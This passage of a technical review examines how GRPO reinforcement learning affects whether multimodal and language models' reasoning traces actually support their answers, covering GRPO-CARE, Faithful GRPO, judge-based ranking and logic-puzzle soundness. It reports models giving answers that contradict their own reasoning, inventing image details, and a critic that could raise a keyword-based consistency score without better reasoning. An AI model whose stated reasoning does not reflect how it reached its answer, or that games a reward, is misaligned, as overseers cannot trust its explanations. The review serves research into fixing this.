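GRPO did best at every level, including on tasks unlike those in training. But GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9% of the GRPO model's responses.

In the golf example, the trained model's trace began much like the untrained model's. In it, the model suggested moving the ball to the tee, but the ball was already there, so its final answer, to hit the ball, fits the scene better. Attention maps, which indicate the image regions the model drew on while writing, highlighted the ball on the tee. Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improved perception, not reasoning. The team's first paper on the benchmark, *Exploring the Effect of Reinforcement Learning on Video Understanding*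 (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar case with an older model. After GRPO, that model made much the same reasoning errors as its fine-tuned counterpart but then gave the right answer.

The probability of a response shows how this can happen. Write $x$ for the video and question, $\tau$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\tau, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, \tau)$$

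Training can raise accuracy through the first term, by making traces that lead to the right option more common, or through the second, by making the right option probable regardless of the trace. Suppose the trace's conclusion is right 45% of the time and an answer taken directly from the video is right 55% of the time. A model that follows its trace then gets less reward on average than one that ignores the trace and answers from the video.

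### Did GRPO lower consistency?

Chen and colleagues say GRPO degrades consistency, but they give no rate for the untrained model or the fine-tuned one, so the 57.9% figure shows only that consistency was low after GRPO. If the untrained model's rate was 50%, GRPO improved it. The other 42.1% of responses are not all contradictions, because a trace with too little reasoning to support its answer also fails the test.

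Later studies did measure consistency before and after GRPO. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, started from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B already fine-tuned on written traces. On MMVU, a video benchmark, GRPO lowered consistency from 82.3% to 79.7% and accuracy from 61.3% to 60.8%. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, consistency fell from 85.2% to 81.3% while accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.4%. Human experts who checked 50 responses per benchmark also found declines in consistency, but the difference was two responses on MMVU and three on MathVista.

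Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found a much larger effect with questions about still images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an outcome reward and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses that were correct but inconsistent rose from 1.7% to 6.2%. They subtract that share from accuracy and call the result *reliability-conditioned accuracy*, which rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. It peaked at about 51.2% within the first 30 steps, then declined while ordinary accuracy stayed above its starting level, as in the invented three-strategy example.

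The effect also depended on the training questions. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K's text-only word problems, inconsistency on the image benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, and accuracy rose by nearly three points. In the matching run on image questions, inconsistency ended at 8.2%, compared with 19% in their main experiment. An answer-only reward therefore doesn't always reduce consistency, and the size of its effect can vary a lot even with the same image data.

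It is also unclear how often a mismatch helps the model. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected about 719,000 responses from four vision models at early, middle and late stages of GRPO. Inconsistency persisted throughout and often grew, and in inconsistent responses the final answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion. This is consistent with a model taking its answer from the image. But Huang and colleagues found the reverse in Video-R1-7B, another video model trained with GRPO. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and only 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a right answer.

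Some of those mismatches may occur because the model matched an option to the wrong letter. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the options but kept the reasoning trace unchanged, their fine-tuned model chose the same answer on only 31.4% of MMVU questions. Its traces often ended by naming a letter, which could belong to a different action after the shuffle. GRPO raised the figure to 49.8%, so by this test the link between trace and answer got stronger.

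### The reward and the KL penalty

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the low consistency rate: the reward covers only the answer, and the KL penalty holds the reasoning trace too close to the reference model. The penalty accumulates token by token, so when a 200-token trace precedes a five-token answer, nearly all of the penalty comes from the trace. A model can then increase its reward with less penalty by changing its answer than by rewriting its reasoning.

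They tested the second explanation by altering the penalty and leaving the reward alone:

| Penalty | Level 1 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 52.3 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| Slowly updated reference model, penalty only on high-accuracy rollouts | 55.1 | 49.2 | 61.7 |
| The same, with separate penalties for trace and answer | 54.8 | 47.5 | 76.8 |
| None | 55.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |

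Removing the penalty raised consistency by 12.1 points, even without a reward for consistency. Splitting it into separate terms for trace and answer raised consistency by 15.1 points over the otherwise identical variant. This is good evidence that the penalty and its uneven weight on trace and answer contributed to the problem. But Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each variant, so the size of these differences is less certain than their direction.

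The evidence on the reward is less direct. Without the penalty, 30% of responses still failed the consistency test, and adding a consistency bonus reduced that share. But there is no rate for the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the answer-only reward created the inconsistency or only failed to remove it.

### Rewarding traces that make the answer likely

GRPO-CARE drops the KL penalty and adds a bonus for correct rollouts whose reasoning leads to their answers. It needs no labelled reasoning steps or outside judge during training. The values below are the typical settings Chen and colleagues list.

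1. The trainer samples a group of rollouts and checks the answers as usual. Only rollouts whose accuracy reward is at least the group's average can earn the bonus. With 0/1 rewards, these are the correct ones. Without this restriction, the bonus would also reinforce wrong answers that follow from wrong traces.

2. A reference model reads the video, the question and a rollout's trace, and the trainer records how probable it finds each token of the answer. The average of those probabilities is the rollout's likelihood:

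$$p = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \pi_\phi(a_i \mid x, \tau, a_{<i})$$

3. The trainer caps $p$ at 0.95, so that a model gains nothing by pushing the likelihood closer to certainty.

4. It averages the capped likelihoods of the correct rollouts and subtracts a margin of 0.01. Each correct rollout at or above this threshold gets a bonus of 0.5.

5. The trainer computes advantages from the total rewards and updates the policy. Every ten steps it also updates the reference model, keeping 99.5% of its old parameters and mixing in 0.5% of the policy's. After 1,000 steps the original parameters would still carry about 61% of the weight. The reference can therefore absorb some of the policy's improvements without following every fluctuation.

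Suppose that four of eight rollouts are correct, with likelihoods of 0.99, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.40. After the cap these are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, which gives a threshold of 0.79. Leaving out the format reward, the first three get a total reward of 1.5, the fourth gets 1 and the wrong rollouts get 0. Their advantages are about +1.15, +0.44 and −0.98. Training still reinforces the fourth trace, which fits its answer poorly, but less than the other three. If all eight answers were correct and two missed the bonus, those two would get an advantage of about −1.73. Plain GRPO would give no update for that group.

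The full method reached 57.0% accuracy at level 1 and 53.4% at level 3. Its consistency was 82.4%, 24.5 points above standard GRPO. Removing the KL penalty accounted for about half the consistency gain and 4.6 of the 6.7 points of accuracy gained at level 3. A stricter variant had the reference model write its own answer from the trace and rewarded the trace if that answer was correct. This variant raised consistency to 86.4%, but its level 3 accuracy was only 49.4%, 4 points below the full method.

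GRPO-CARE may add less outside video. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead reward agreement between correct traces. They found that GRPO-CARE beat plain GRPO by only half a point across five mathematics benchmarks.

A consistency bonus can't detect a false trace that agrees with its answer. Suppose a trace contains the false claim that the golfer has just cleaned the ball, followed by the conclusion that the next step is to hit it, and the final answer matches that conclusion. The reference model will probably assign the answer a high likelihood. That model also has the video, but the formula for $p$ scores only the answer's tokens, not the claims in $\tau$. Restricting the bonus to correct answers wouldn't exclude this trace, because its answer is correct. A trace that describes the scene accurately but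 doesn't clearly favor one of two actions could even result in a lower likelihood for the answer and miss the bonus.

Other consistency rewards share this limit. Huang and colleagues shuffle the options, have the model answer again from the same trace, and give the largest bonus if both answers are correct. This raised accuracy on MMVU to 65.6% and consistency to 82.8%, just above the model's 82.3% before GRPO. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to score whether a trace supports its answer. Using this score as a reward cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency on visual puzzles from 16.3% to 3.4%. But with a 2-billion-parameter model on one mathematics benchmark, inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8% and accuracy fell, perhaps because such a small model seldom wrote reasoning worth rewarding. *Faithful GRPO* treats consistency as a constraint on training instead of a bonus.

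### Ranking the correct rollouts

Jia and colleagues took a broader approach and had a judge compare the reasoning in all the correct rollouts for a question. The judge, an open-weight language model called gpt-oss-20b, looks for contradictions, leaps and calculation errors, and sorts the rollouts into tiers, with ties allowed. If $K$ rollouts are correct, and rollout $i$ ranks above $b_i$ of the others and ties with $c_i$, its score is

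$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{K-1}$$

The trainer subtracts the average score $\bar{s}$ from each rollout's score and adds the result to the usual reward of 1. Suppose rollout A ranks first, B and C tie, and D comes last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. If the group also contains four wrong rollouts with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.5 and D's advantage is zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages D's reasoning, even though its answer was correct.

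Jia and colleagues compared this with two other ways of scoring traces. One used a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, and the other had the same judge grade each trace separately. All figures are percentages averaged over the five image benchmarks:

| Reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
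| Answer and PRM | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Answer and separate grades | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Answer and ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Most of the improvement over the answer-only reward came from having a language model judge the reasoning at all. Ranking the responses in each group, instead of grading them separately, added a further 2.4 points. Ranking also needs one call to the judge per group instead of one per rollout, and its rewards varied less in a test that repeated the judgments on the same responses.

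The judge can penalise a bad argument that GRPO-CARE would miss, such as an invalid calculation that ends in the stated answer. But it reads only text, so it can't check a trace's claims about the image. Under the separate-grading instructions, it must not count a claim as an error if the claim could plausibly come from the image. The judge that measured inconsistency sometimes flagged a good response when the question's options appeared only in the image, because it couldn't match the chosen letter to the option described in the trace.

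### Consistency in models that judge screen actions

A mismatch between reasoning and answer causes practical problems when another system acts on the answer. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for AI agents that operate computers. Before the agent clicks, types or scrolls, the critic reads the goal, the history, a screenshot and the proposed action, then writes a reason and a yes-or-no verdict. During GRPO, the critic sometimes gave reasons supporting an action and then rejected that action.

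Wu and colleagues added a reward for consistency between the reason and the verdict. To determine which verdict a reason supports, a program compares its count of words and phrases such as "relevant" and "valid" with its count of others such as "incorrect" and "error". If the counts are equal, a language model, Qwen3-8B, makes the decision. The consistency reward has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.9 for accuracy, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can greatly increase its effect. If all 16 verdicts in a group are correct and well formatted, only the consistency reward differs, and dividing by the small standard deviation makes the advantages as large as those that differences in accuracy would produce. The same happens when all 16 verdicts are wrong, so this reward, unlike GRPO-CARE's, can reinforce a bad reason because it matches a wrong verdict.

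Consistency rose from 90.51% with plain GRPO to 99.59% with the added reward. Accuracy fell from 66.12% to 65.31%, or six fewer correct answers out of 738. But Wu and colleagues measured consistency with the same rule that supplied the reward, so the score would also rise if the critic merely learned to use words from the list that matched its verdict.

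## Spatial questions about images: inconsistency rises as accuracy rises

Most of the drops in consistency in the video and still-image studies were only a few percentage points. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti and colleagues recorded a much larger drop as they trained a model on questions about where things are in a photograph, such as which of two objects is nearer to the camera or whether to turn left or right to follow a road sign. Over 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the inconsistency rate (the share of all responses whose answer does not follow from the trace) rose from 7.4% to 26.1%.

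### How the traces and answers drifted apart

The model was again Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and training had two stages. In the first, a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote about 45,000 traces for 6,000 questions, using a tree search that tries several next steps at each point and explores more heavily the branches that end in correct answers. Each step gives the coordinates of a box around the image region it refers to. Some traces include a wrong branch, followed by a stock phrase of doubt and a correct branch. Supervised fine-tuning on these traces produced the starting checkpoint for reinforcement learning. The search scored branches only by their final answers, so final-answer correctness determined which traces the model imitated even before reinforcement learning began.

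In the second stage, Kancheti and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on about 49,000 questions, with five rollouts each. They mostly picked questions that the untrained model got right in some of four tries but not all, because rollouts that all get the same reward give no update. They then tested the model on about 6,300 questions from seven benchmarks.

GPT-5.4 judged consistency on these benchmarks without seeing the images. Kancheti and colleagues used a different judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, to supply rewards in the training runs meant to fix the inconsistency, so a model could not score well just by learning the quirks of the judge that rewarded it.

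In one test photograph, a red box marks a lamp and a blue box marks a pillow, and the question is which object is closer to the camera. After training with plain GRPO, the model concluded in its trace that the lamp was closer but correctly answered "pillow". For another photograph, it wrote that there were two giraffes and then correctly answered three.

Inconsistency was worst on MindCube (57.1%), where the model has to piece together a scene from several images, and on OmniSpatial (44.0%), which covers three-dimensional and changing scenes. If the overall figure weights the seven benchmarks equally, the other five averaged about 16%. TreeVGR and ViGoRL-Spatial, two published models that other teams had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, had overall rates of 26.0% and 16.2%. The April 2026 version of the paper by Kancheti and colleagues gives plain GRPO's rate as 24.5%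 in the abstract but 26.1% in the body. The abstract of the COLM 2026 conference version gives 26.1%.

These rates include wrong answers, so they don't show directly whether the model produced fewer correct answers with supporting traces. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points and inconsistency by 18.7. Assuming the same fraction of inconsistent responses was correct at the start and the end, the share of responses that were both correct and consistent fell if that fraction was above about 40%. If instead inconsistent responses were correct as often as consistent ones, the share fell from about 53% to 48%.

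Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in separate experiments, reported in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B without first fine-tuning it on written traces. They trained on about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting, and in some runs added 2,100 geometry problems, where the right answer depends more on explicit working. With or without the geometry problems, consistency often declined during training while accuracy rose. Three judge models agreed unanimously on 89% to 94% of the responses from published models, so the trend is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one judge. But results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data. The direction of the change reported in *Faithful GRPO* is therefore more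 reliable than its size.

### Is the image a better guide than the trace?

A possible explanation is that the model answers these questions better without a trace. Before any training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 64.17% when it answered directly and 59.71% when it wrote a trace first:

| Benchmark | Untrained, direct | Untrained, with trace | After GRPO | After Faithful GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench 2D (positions in the picture) | 77.2 | 75.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
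| CV-Bench 3D (depth and distance) | 83.8 | 76.1 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MindCube | 35.1 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| MMVP (visual details and relations) | 75.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| OmniSpatial | 45.2 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 44.8 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 69.0 | 63.1 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| SAT-Real (movement and interaction) | 63.1 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 65.7 |
| Average | 64.17 | 59.71 | 65.17 | 67.16 |

Two rounds of training on traces thus left the plain GRPO model only one point above the untrained model answering directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they tested eight models, all trained from this base, on thirteen spatial benchmarks. Six did better without a trace, including ViGoRL (62.5% without, 60.7% with) and TreeVGR (62.6% and 61.1%), and seven failed to beat the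 base model's direct answers. When Zhao and colleagues cut ViGoRL's thinking short with an empty stock phrase, its accuracy rose on all five of their main benchmarks.

As in the earlier video example, a model in this position can earn more reward by ignoring its reasoning trace and answering from the image. But this explains the rising inconsistency only if the model doesn't already answer this way before training, and if rewarding answers can teach it to.

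In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) had open models answer left-or-right questions about 151 photographs, then mirrored each photograph so that the correct answer flipped. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image, mirroring moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's direct answers by 77.5 points. When Zhang kept the model's own written reasoning in place, minus its concluding sentence, mirroring moved the answers by only 0.7 points. So before training, the model could distinguish left from right but mostly stopped using the image once it had written out its reasoning.

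Zhang then fine-tuned a related model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on computer-drawn scenes. Each example paired an image with the model's own reasoning trace, and the model was trained only on the final answer letter. The correct letter contradicted the trace in only 13.3% of examples. After one pass through 5,040 examples, the effect of mirroring real photographs rose from 1.3 points to 90.7, and the accuracy lost by writing a trace shrank from 3.0 points to 0.1. Training on correct answers after imperfect traces had taught the model to use the image again when answering.

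This was a trial on one model with supervised labels and frozen traces, whereas GRPO can also improve the traces. Still, it shows how little contradiction a model needs to see before its answers stop depending on the text. Zhang regards the change as a repair, since a model that checks the image again can recover from a false sentence. The consistency judge in *Faithful GRPO* would count the same recovery as a failure unless the trace mentions it. When Zhang changed the image but left Claude Opus 5.5's earlier reasoning in place, the model followed the new image and explicitly noted the correction in 8% of replies on one test set and 33% on another.

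The benchmark scores fit this explanation less well. If the advantage of direct answering caused the inconsistency, inconsistency should be worst where that advantage is largest. The advantage is largest on CV-Bench 3D (7.7 points) and RealWorldQA (6.0), but inconsistency was worst on MindCube and OmniSpatial, where the advantage is 4.3 and 4.8 points. On OmniSpatial, the GRPO model contradicted itself 44% of the time, yet it scored only half a point higher than the untrained model did with a trace, and more than four points lower than the untrained model did when answering directly. If the GRPO model was ignoring its traces there, this improved its accuracy very little.

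Part of the mismatch may arise because a model that ignores its trace looks inconsistent only when the trace's conclusion differs from the image-based answer, which will happen more often where traces are poor. The habit of answering directly from the image can also spread from easy depth questions, where it helps, to harder questions, where it doesn't. The advantage of direct answering is a good reason to expect answers to become somewhat detached from traces, but it can't by itself explain the pattern across benchmarks.

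### Traces that describe the wrong picture

Consistency is only half of what went wrong. In one response, the plain GRPO model misread a sign marked "Entering" as "Exiting". To measure grounding, Kancheti and colleagues split each trace into sentences and have a judge compare them with the image. The judge also sees the question and the earlier sentences, and marks each sentence correct, incorrect or skip. "Skip" is for sentences that make no claim about the image, such as plans and arithmetic. The score is

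$$R_S = \frac{\text{number of correct sentences}}{\text{number of correct sentences} + \text{number of incorrect sentences}}$$

A trace with three correct sentences, one incorrect and one skipped scores 0.75.

The plain GRPO model averaged 72.7% across the seven benchmarks but scored 37.3% on MindCube, where most of its claims about the scene were false. TreeVGR scored 81.9%, even though its inconsistency rate was almost the same as plain GRPO's. These scores are for finished models, so they don't show that GRPO made grounding worse.

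As a more direct test, Kancheti and colleagues' study of thirteen benchmarks replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the correct answer, "Cannot determine from the image", as an option. The untrained model chose it 76.4% of the time when answering directly but only 43.4% of the time with a reasoning trace. ViGoRL chose it 31.0% of the time and TreeVGR 11.4%. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, ViGoRL gave coordinates for a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image and answered that it was below the trees.

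Without the extra option, ViGoRL matched the original answers 43.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for random guessing. General knowledge about caves and trees therefore gives a model some chance of answering correctly without using the image. When such a guess is right, an outcome reward will reinforce the trace, including any visual details the model invented to support the guess. Asking the untrained model for a trace also made it much more likely to invent visual details, so training isn't the only cause.

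### Turning trace quality into constraints

*Faithful GRPO* keeps the answer reward and adds requirements that the trace has to meet on average. Three scores measure the trace:

- The consistency reward $R_C$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer follows from the trace and 0 otherwise.
- The semantic grounding reward $R_S$ is the sentence score above.
- The spatial grounding reward $R_G$ compares the boxes in the trace with boxes that people or earlier datasets have marked on the image. It uses a measure of overlap that also takes account of the distance between the boxes' centres and the difference in their shapes.

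The first two apply only to rollouts with correct answers. This mask serves the same purpose as the restriction on GRPO-CARE's likelihood bonus. Spatial grounding applies only to questions from the two datasets that come with marked boxes.

The aim is to maximise the task reward while keeping the average of each score above a threshold:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_k] \ge \tau_k \quad \text{for } k = C, S, G$$

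The thresholds are 0.95 for consistency and semantic grounding and 0.7 for spatial grounding (the appendix lists 0.65). Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k$, a weight that sets how much the score counts. All three start at 1. After each batch with at least eight rollouts to which a constraint applies, the trainer adjusts its weight by dual ascent, which in its standard form is

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar{R}_k),\ 0,\ 5\big)$$

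where $\bar{R}_k$ is the batch average. If average consistency is 0.75, the shortfall is 0.20 and the weight rises from 1 to 1.01. If every trace is consistent, the weight falls by 0.0025. Weights therefore change slowly and can rise much faster than they fall, since a score can be far below 0.95 but never more than 0.05 above it.

Kancheti and colleagues call these hard constraints, but with the cap of 5, training can continue even when a threshold is unmet. Semantic grounding reached 86.0% on the test benchmarks, below the 95% threshold set for training, though the tests used a different judge and different questions.

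### How group averages cancel a signal

A simpler design would add all the scores together and run GRPO on the total. The trouble is that GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes anything the rollouts have in common. Suppose three of five rollouts are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a consistent trace earns another 1:

| Case | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Every trace is consistent | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | +0.82 for correct, −1.22 for wrong |
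| No trace is consistent | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.82 for correct, −1.22 for wrong |
| Every trace is consistent, but only correct rollouts can earn the bonus | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | +0.82 for correct, −1.22 for wrong |

The update is the same in all three cases. The consistency reward has an effect only when a group contains both consistent and inconsistent rollouts, so it does nothing to discourage contradictions if every rollout in the group has them.

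*Faithful GRPO* instead normalises each score separately within the group and then adds the results, weighted by the multipliers. Apart from any final rescaling, a rollout's advantage is

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{task}} + \lambda_C A_i^{C} + \lambda_S A_i^{S} + \lambda_G A_i^{G}$$

The idea of normalising each reward separately comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Its simplest example has two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1. Under the GRPO formula above, the better rollout gets an advantage of +1 whether it scores higher on one reward or on both. With separate normalisation, it gets +1 if it scores higher on one and +2 if it scores higher on both.

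Separate normalisation also preserves the influence of scores that vary only a little. Suppose the three correct rollouts have grounding scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. If the trainer adds these to the accuracy reward and normalises the total, the best-grounded trace gets an advantage only 0.21 higher than the worst-grounded. If it normalises grounding separately among the correct rollouts, the difference is 2.45. However, scores of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 would produce the same difference, so small errors by the judge can have large effects.

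Normalising each reward separately doesn't help when every rollout gets the same score, however. The advantage for that reward is zero under either method, and a larger multiplier leaves it at zero. Separate normalisation also doesn't prevent two opposed rewards from cancelling. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts where one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives no update. They point out that the separately normalised advantages are not zero. That is true of each reward, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and still add up to zero.

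Training with *Faithful GRPO* probably produced few groups in which every trace was inconsistent. At the starting rate of 7.4%, five independent rollouts would all be inconsistent about twice in a million groups, and about a third of groups would contain at least one inconsistent trace to learn from. Even at MindCube's 57.1%, only 6% of groups would be entirely inconsistent. Real rollouts for the same question are not independent, so entirely inconsistent groups are more common than these estimates. Applying the constraint early helps, while the model has plenty of consistent traces to reinforce.

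### Which parts of the remedy matter

Kancheti and colleagues compared several versions on the seven benchmarks:

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.16 | 26.12 |
| Scores added together | 64.97 | 4.22 |
| Scores multiplied together | 63.47 | 19.61 |
| Separate normalisation, consistency only | 66.16 | 0.54 |
| Separate normalisation, all three scores, fixed multipliers | 66.32 | 1.11 |
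| Separate normalisation, all three scores, adaptive multipliers | 67.16 | 1.73 |

Just adding the scores together removed more than four-fifths of the inconsistency, with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy, consistency on correct answers and box placement each made up a third of this reward. Cancellation within groups evidently left enough of the signal for the model to learn from.

The multiplied version gave half the reward for an answer that was both correct and consistent, and half for good boxes in a well-formatted response. It did much worse, perhaps because the box half did not depend on the answer. A wrong answer with perfect boxes earned 0.5, as much as a correct and consistent answer with useless boxes. A correct answer that contradicted its trace earned nothing from the first half, just like a wrong answer.

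Requiring both correctness and consistency can work in other settings, but it can also create a new shortcut. When Zhao and colleagues gave full credit only to correct answers with consistent traces, it helped keep answers and traces aligned. They then used this reward with training examples that sometimes included a hint, either a caption or the opening of a trace, which could be right or misleading. The model learned to follow the helpful hints, which was an easy way to be both correct and consistent, but it did not learn to tell good hints from bad ones.

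Separate normalisation seems to improve results further, but the versions compared differ in more than their normalisation. The added-together version had no semantic grounding score, and the consistency-only version had no box score. Kancheti and colleagues regard separate normalisation as the main reason for the gains.

The adaptive multipliers contribute much less. Compared with fixed weights of 1, they raised accuracy by 0.84 points and inconsistency by 0.62. The accuracy figure is an unweighted average across benchmarks, one with only 150 questions and another with 300. Treating the questions as independent gives it a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. Comparing models on the same questions should reduce that error, but differences between training runs add to it, and Zhao and colleagues found those differences to be large. The evidence that the multipliers need to adapt is therefore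 weak, but a fall in inconsistency from 26% to 1% or 2% is far too big to be noise.

The full method's two-point accuracy gain over plain GRPO is also uneven. MindCube accounts for more than half of it, and accuracy fell on MMVP and SAT-Real. On MMVP, OmniSpatial and RealWorldQA, the untrained model answering directly scored higher than *Faithful GRPO*. With a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 1.1 points. Reasoning and accuracy can improve together here, but the constraints improved the reasoning traces far more than the answers.

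The full method raised semantic grounding from 72.7% to 86.0% overall and from 37.3% to 60.1% on MindCube, but these figures depend on how reliable the judges are. Kancheti and colleagues report that two judges agreed almost perfectly on whether final answers matched the reference, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.997. It is harder to judge whether an argument supports its answer or whether a chair is behind a table. The grounding judge used in training is an open vision-language model, and Zhang found such models unreliable at this kind of spatial judgement. Using GPT-5.4 for evaluation guards against errors specific to the training judge, but not against errors that both models make.

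The judge's instructions are also unclear. The consistency prompt describes an "uncertain" verdict for vague traces but then allows only yes or no. For grounding, one passage of the paper counts a repeated claim without new evidence as incorrect, but the prompt instructs the judge to count an accurate restatement as correct in one place and to skip it in another. How the judge treats repetition matters because the constrained model repeats itself. In its answer about the giraffes, four sentences in a row give the count as three. If the judge counts each one as correct, a single accurate observation can outweigh several mistakes elsewhere in the trace.

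Such a trace would also pass the consistency test whether the model counted the giraffes in writing or picked the answer first and then wrote sentences to match. Telling the two cases apart requires a test of causal importance.

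## Logic puzzles: correct answers from invalid deductions

The studies of videos and photographs mostly relied on language models to judge whether a trace supported its answer. In formal logic, a program can check whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. In March 2026, Luoxin Chen, Yichi Zhou and Huishuai Zhang (a different team from the one behind *GRPO-CARE*) used such checks as a training reward in a method called PRoSFI (Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates). For comparison, they trained a model with an outcome reward. Its accuracy on hard puzzles roughly doubled, but most of its correct answers came after invalid reasoning.

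### A deduction from ProverQA

The puzzles come from ProverQA, a set of 1,500 problems that Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*. Their software builds each problem backwards from the statement to be tested, sampling logical rules and using the theorem prover Prover9 to find which facts the rules need. A language model then turns the formulas into sentences about a named person or animal. Easy problems take one or two steps, medium ones three to five, and hard ones six to nine.

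One medium problem asks whether Sawyer is a successful dancer. Its relevant premises are:

- Sawyer is a poet.
- Sawyer is either a musician or a poet, but not both.
- Sawyer is a performer.
- If Sawyer is a performer, he either has good dance skills or is a musician, but not both.
- Sawyer has charisma.
- If Sawyer has good dance skills and charisma, he is a successful dancer.

The proof takes three steps. Sawyer is a poet, so he is not a musician. He is a performer but not a musician, so he has good dance skills. He has good dance skills and charisma, so he is a successful dancer. The problem also includes irrelevant facts, such as Alice being a poet, and lists the premises in shuffled order.

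### How accuracy outran soundness

Chen and colleagues removed the problems whose answer was "uncertain" and set aside 64 of the rest at each difficulty level for testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the remaining 769. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. They sampled 16 responses to each test problem, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was valid.

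The first two rows below are their results on the hard problems, and the other two follow by arithmetic:

| Measure (%) | Before training | After answer-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46.0 | 91.31 |
| Correct answers with a sound trace | 9.0 | 21.97 |
| Correct answers with an unsound trace | 37.0 | 69.34 |
| Sound share of correct answers | 19.6 | 24.1 |

Soundness more than doubled, so these figures don't support the warning in Chen and colleagues' introduction that outcome-only rewards can degrade reasoning. The share of correct answers with sound traces also rose by four or five points, though with only 64 test problems that could be chance. Accuracy rose much more than soundness, and responses with unsound traces accounted for about 71% of the accuracy gain.

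This left GRPO with only a weak training signal for correcting the remaining flaws. Assuming that sound traces always reach the right answer, the share of unsound traces that also reached it and earned the full reward ($\beta$ in Wen and colleagues' theorem) rose from about 41% to 89% over training.

Some of those successes may have been guesses. With "uncertain" answers removed, a random guess is right half the time. The untrained model did worse than that, perhaps because it sometimes chose "uncertain", which the sample prompt for the answer-only run still lists as an option. Learning never to choose it would raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. But if the trained model worked out some answers reliably and guessed the rest at random, it would have to work out about 83% of all answers to reach 91.31%, and lucky guesses would supply only about 9 points. That would leave the other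 60 points of correct answers with unsound traces unexplained.

Two examples of typical errors suggest how invalid deductions can still produce correct answers. In the first, the model went from "Miracle is community-oriented" to "not self-centered" and then to "selfless", treating related words as logically equivalent. In the second, it noted that Alvaro was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing goals, and concluded that he had overcome the challenge, which no premise supported. Because a language model wrote ProverQA's rules to fit common sense, plausible leaps like these may often lead to the right answer.

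Qi and colleagues tested for reliance on background knowledge by deleting the general rules from 60 problems. GPT-4o's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 68% to 45%, so it was mostly using the rules. This result doesn't rule out reliance on background knowledge in a model repeatedly reinforced for correct answers.

### A maze experiment in which soundness fell

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured validity with a program instead of a judge. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving a path, each model wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. The program replayed those steps and rejected the whole trace if any step was illegal, such as exploring a wall.

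They then applied GRPO to two models trained on different kinds of maze. Each row gives results on the kind of maze used in training:

| Training mazes | Accuracy (%) | Valid share of correct answers (%) | Soundness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
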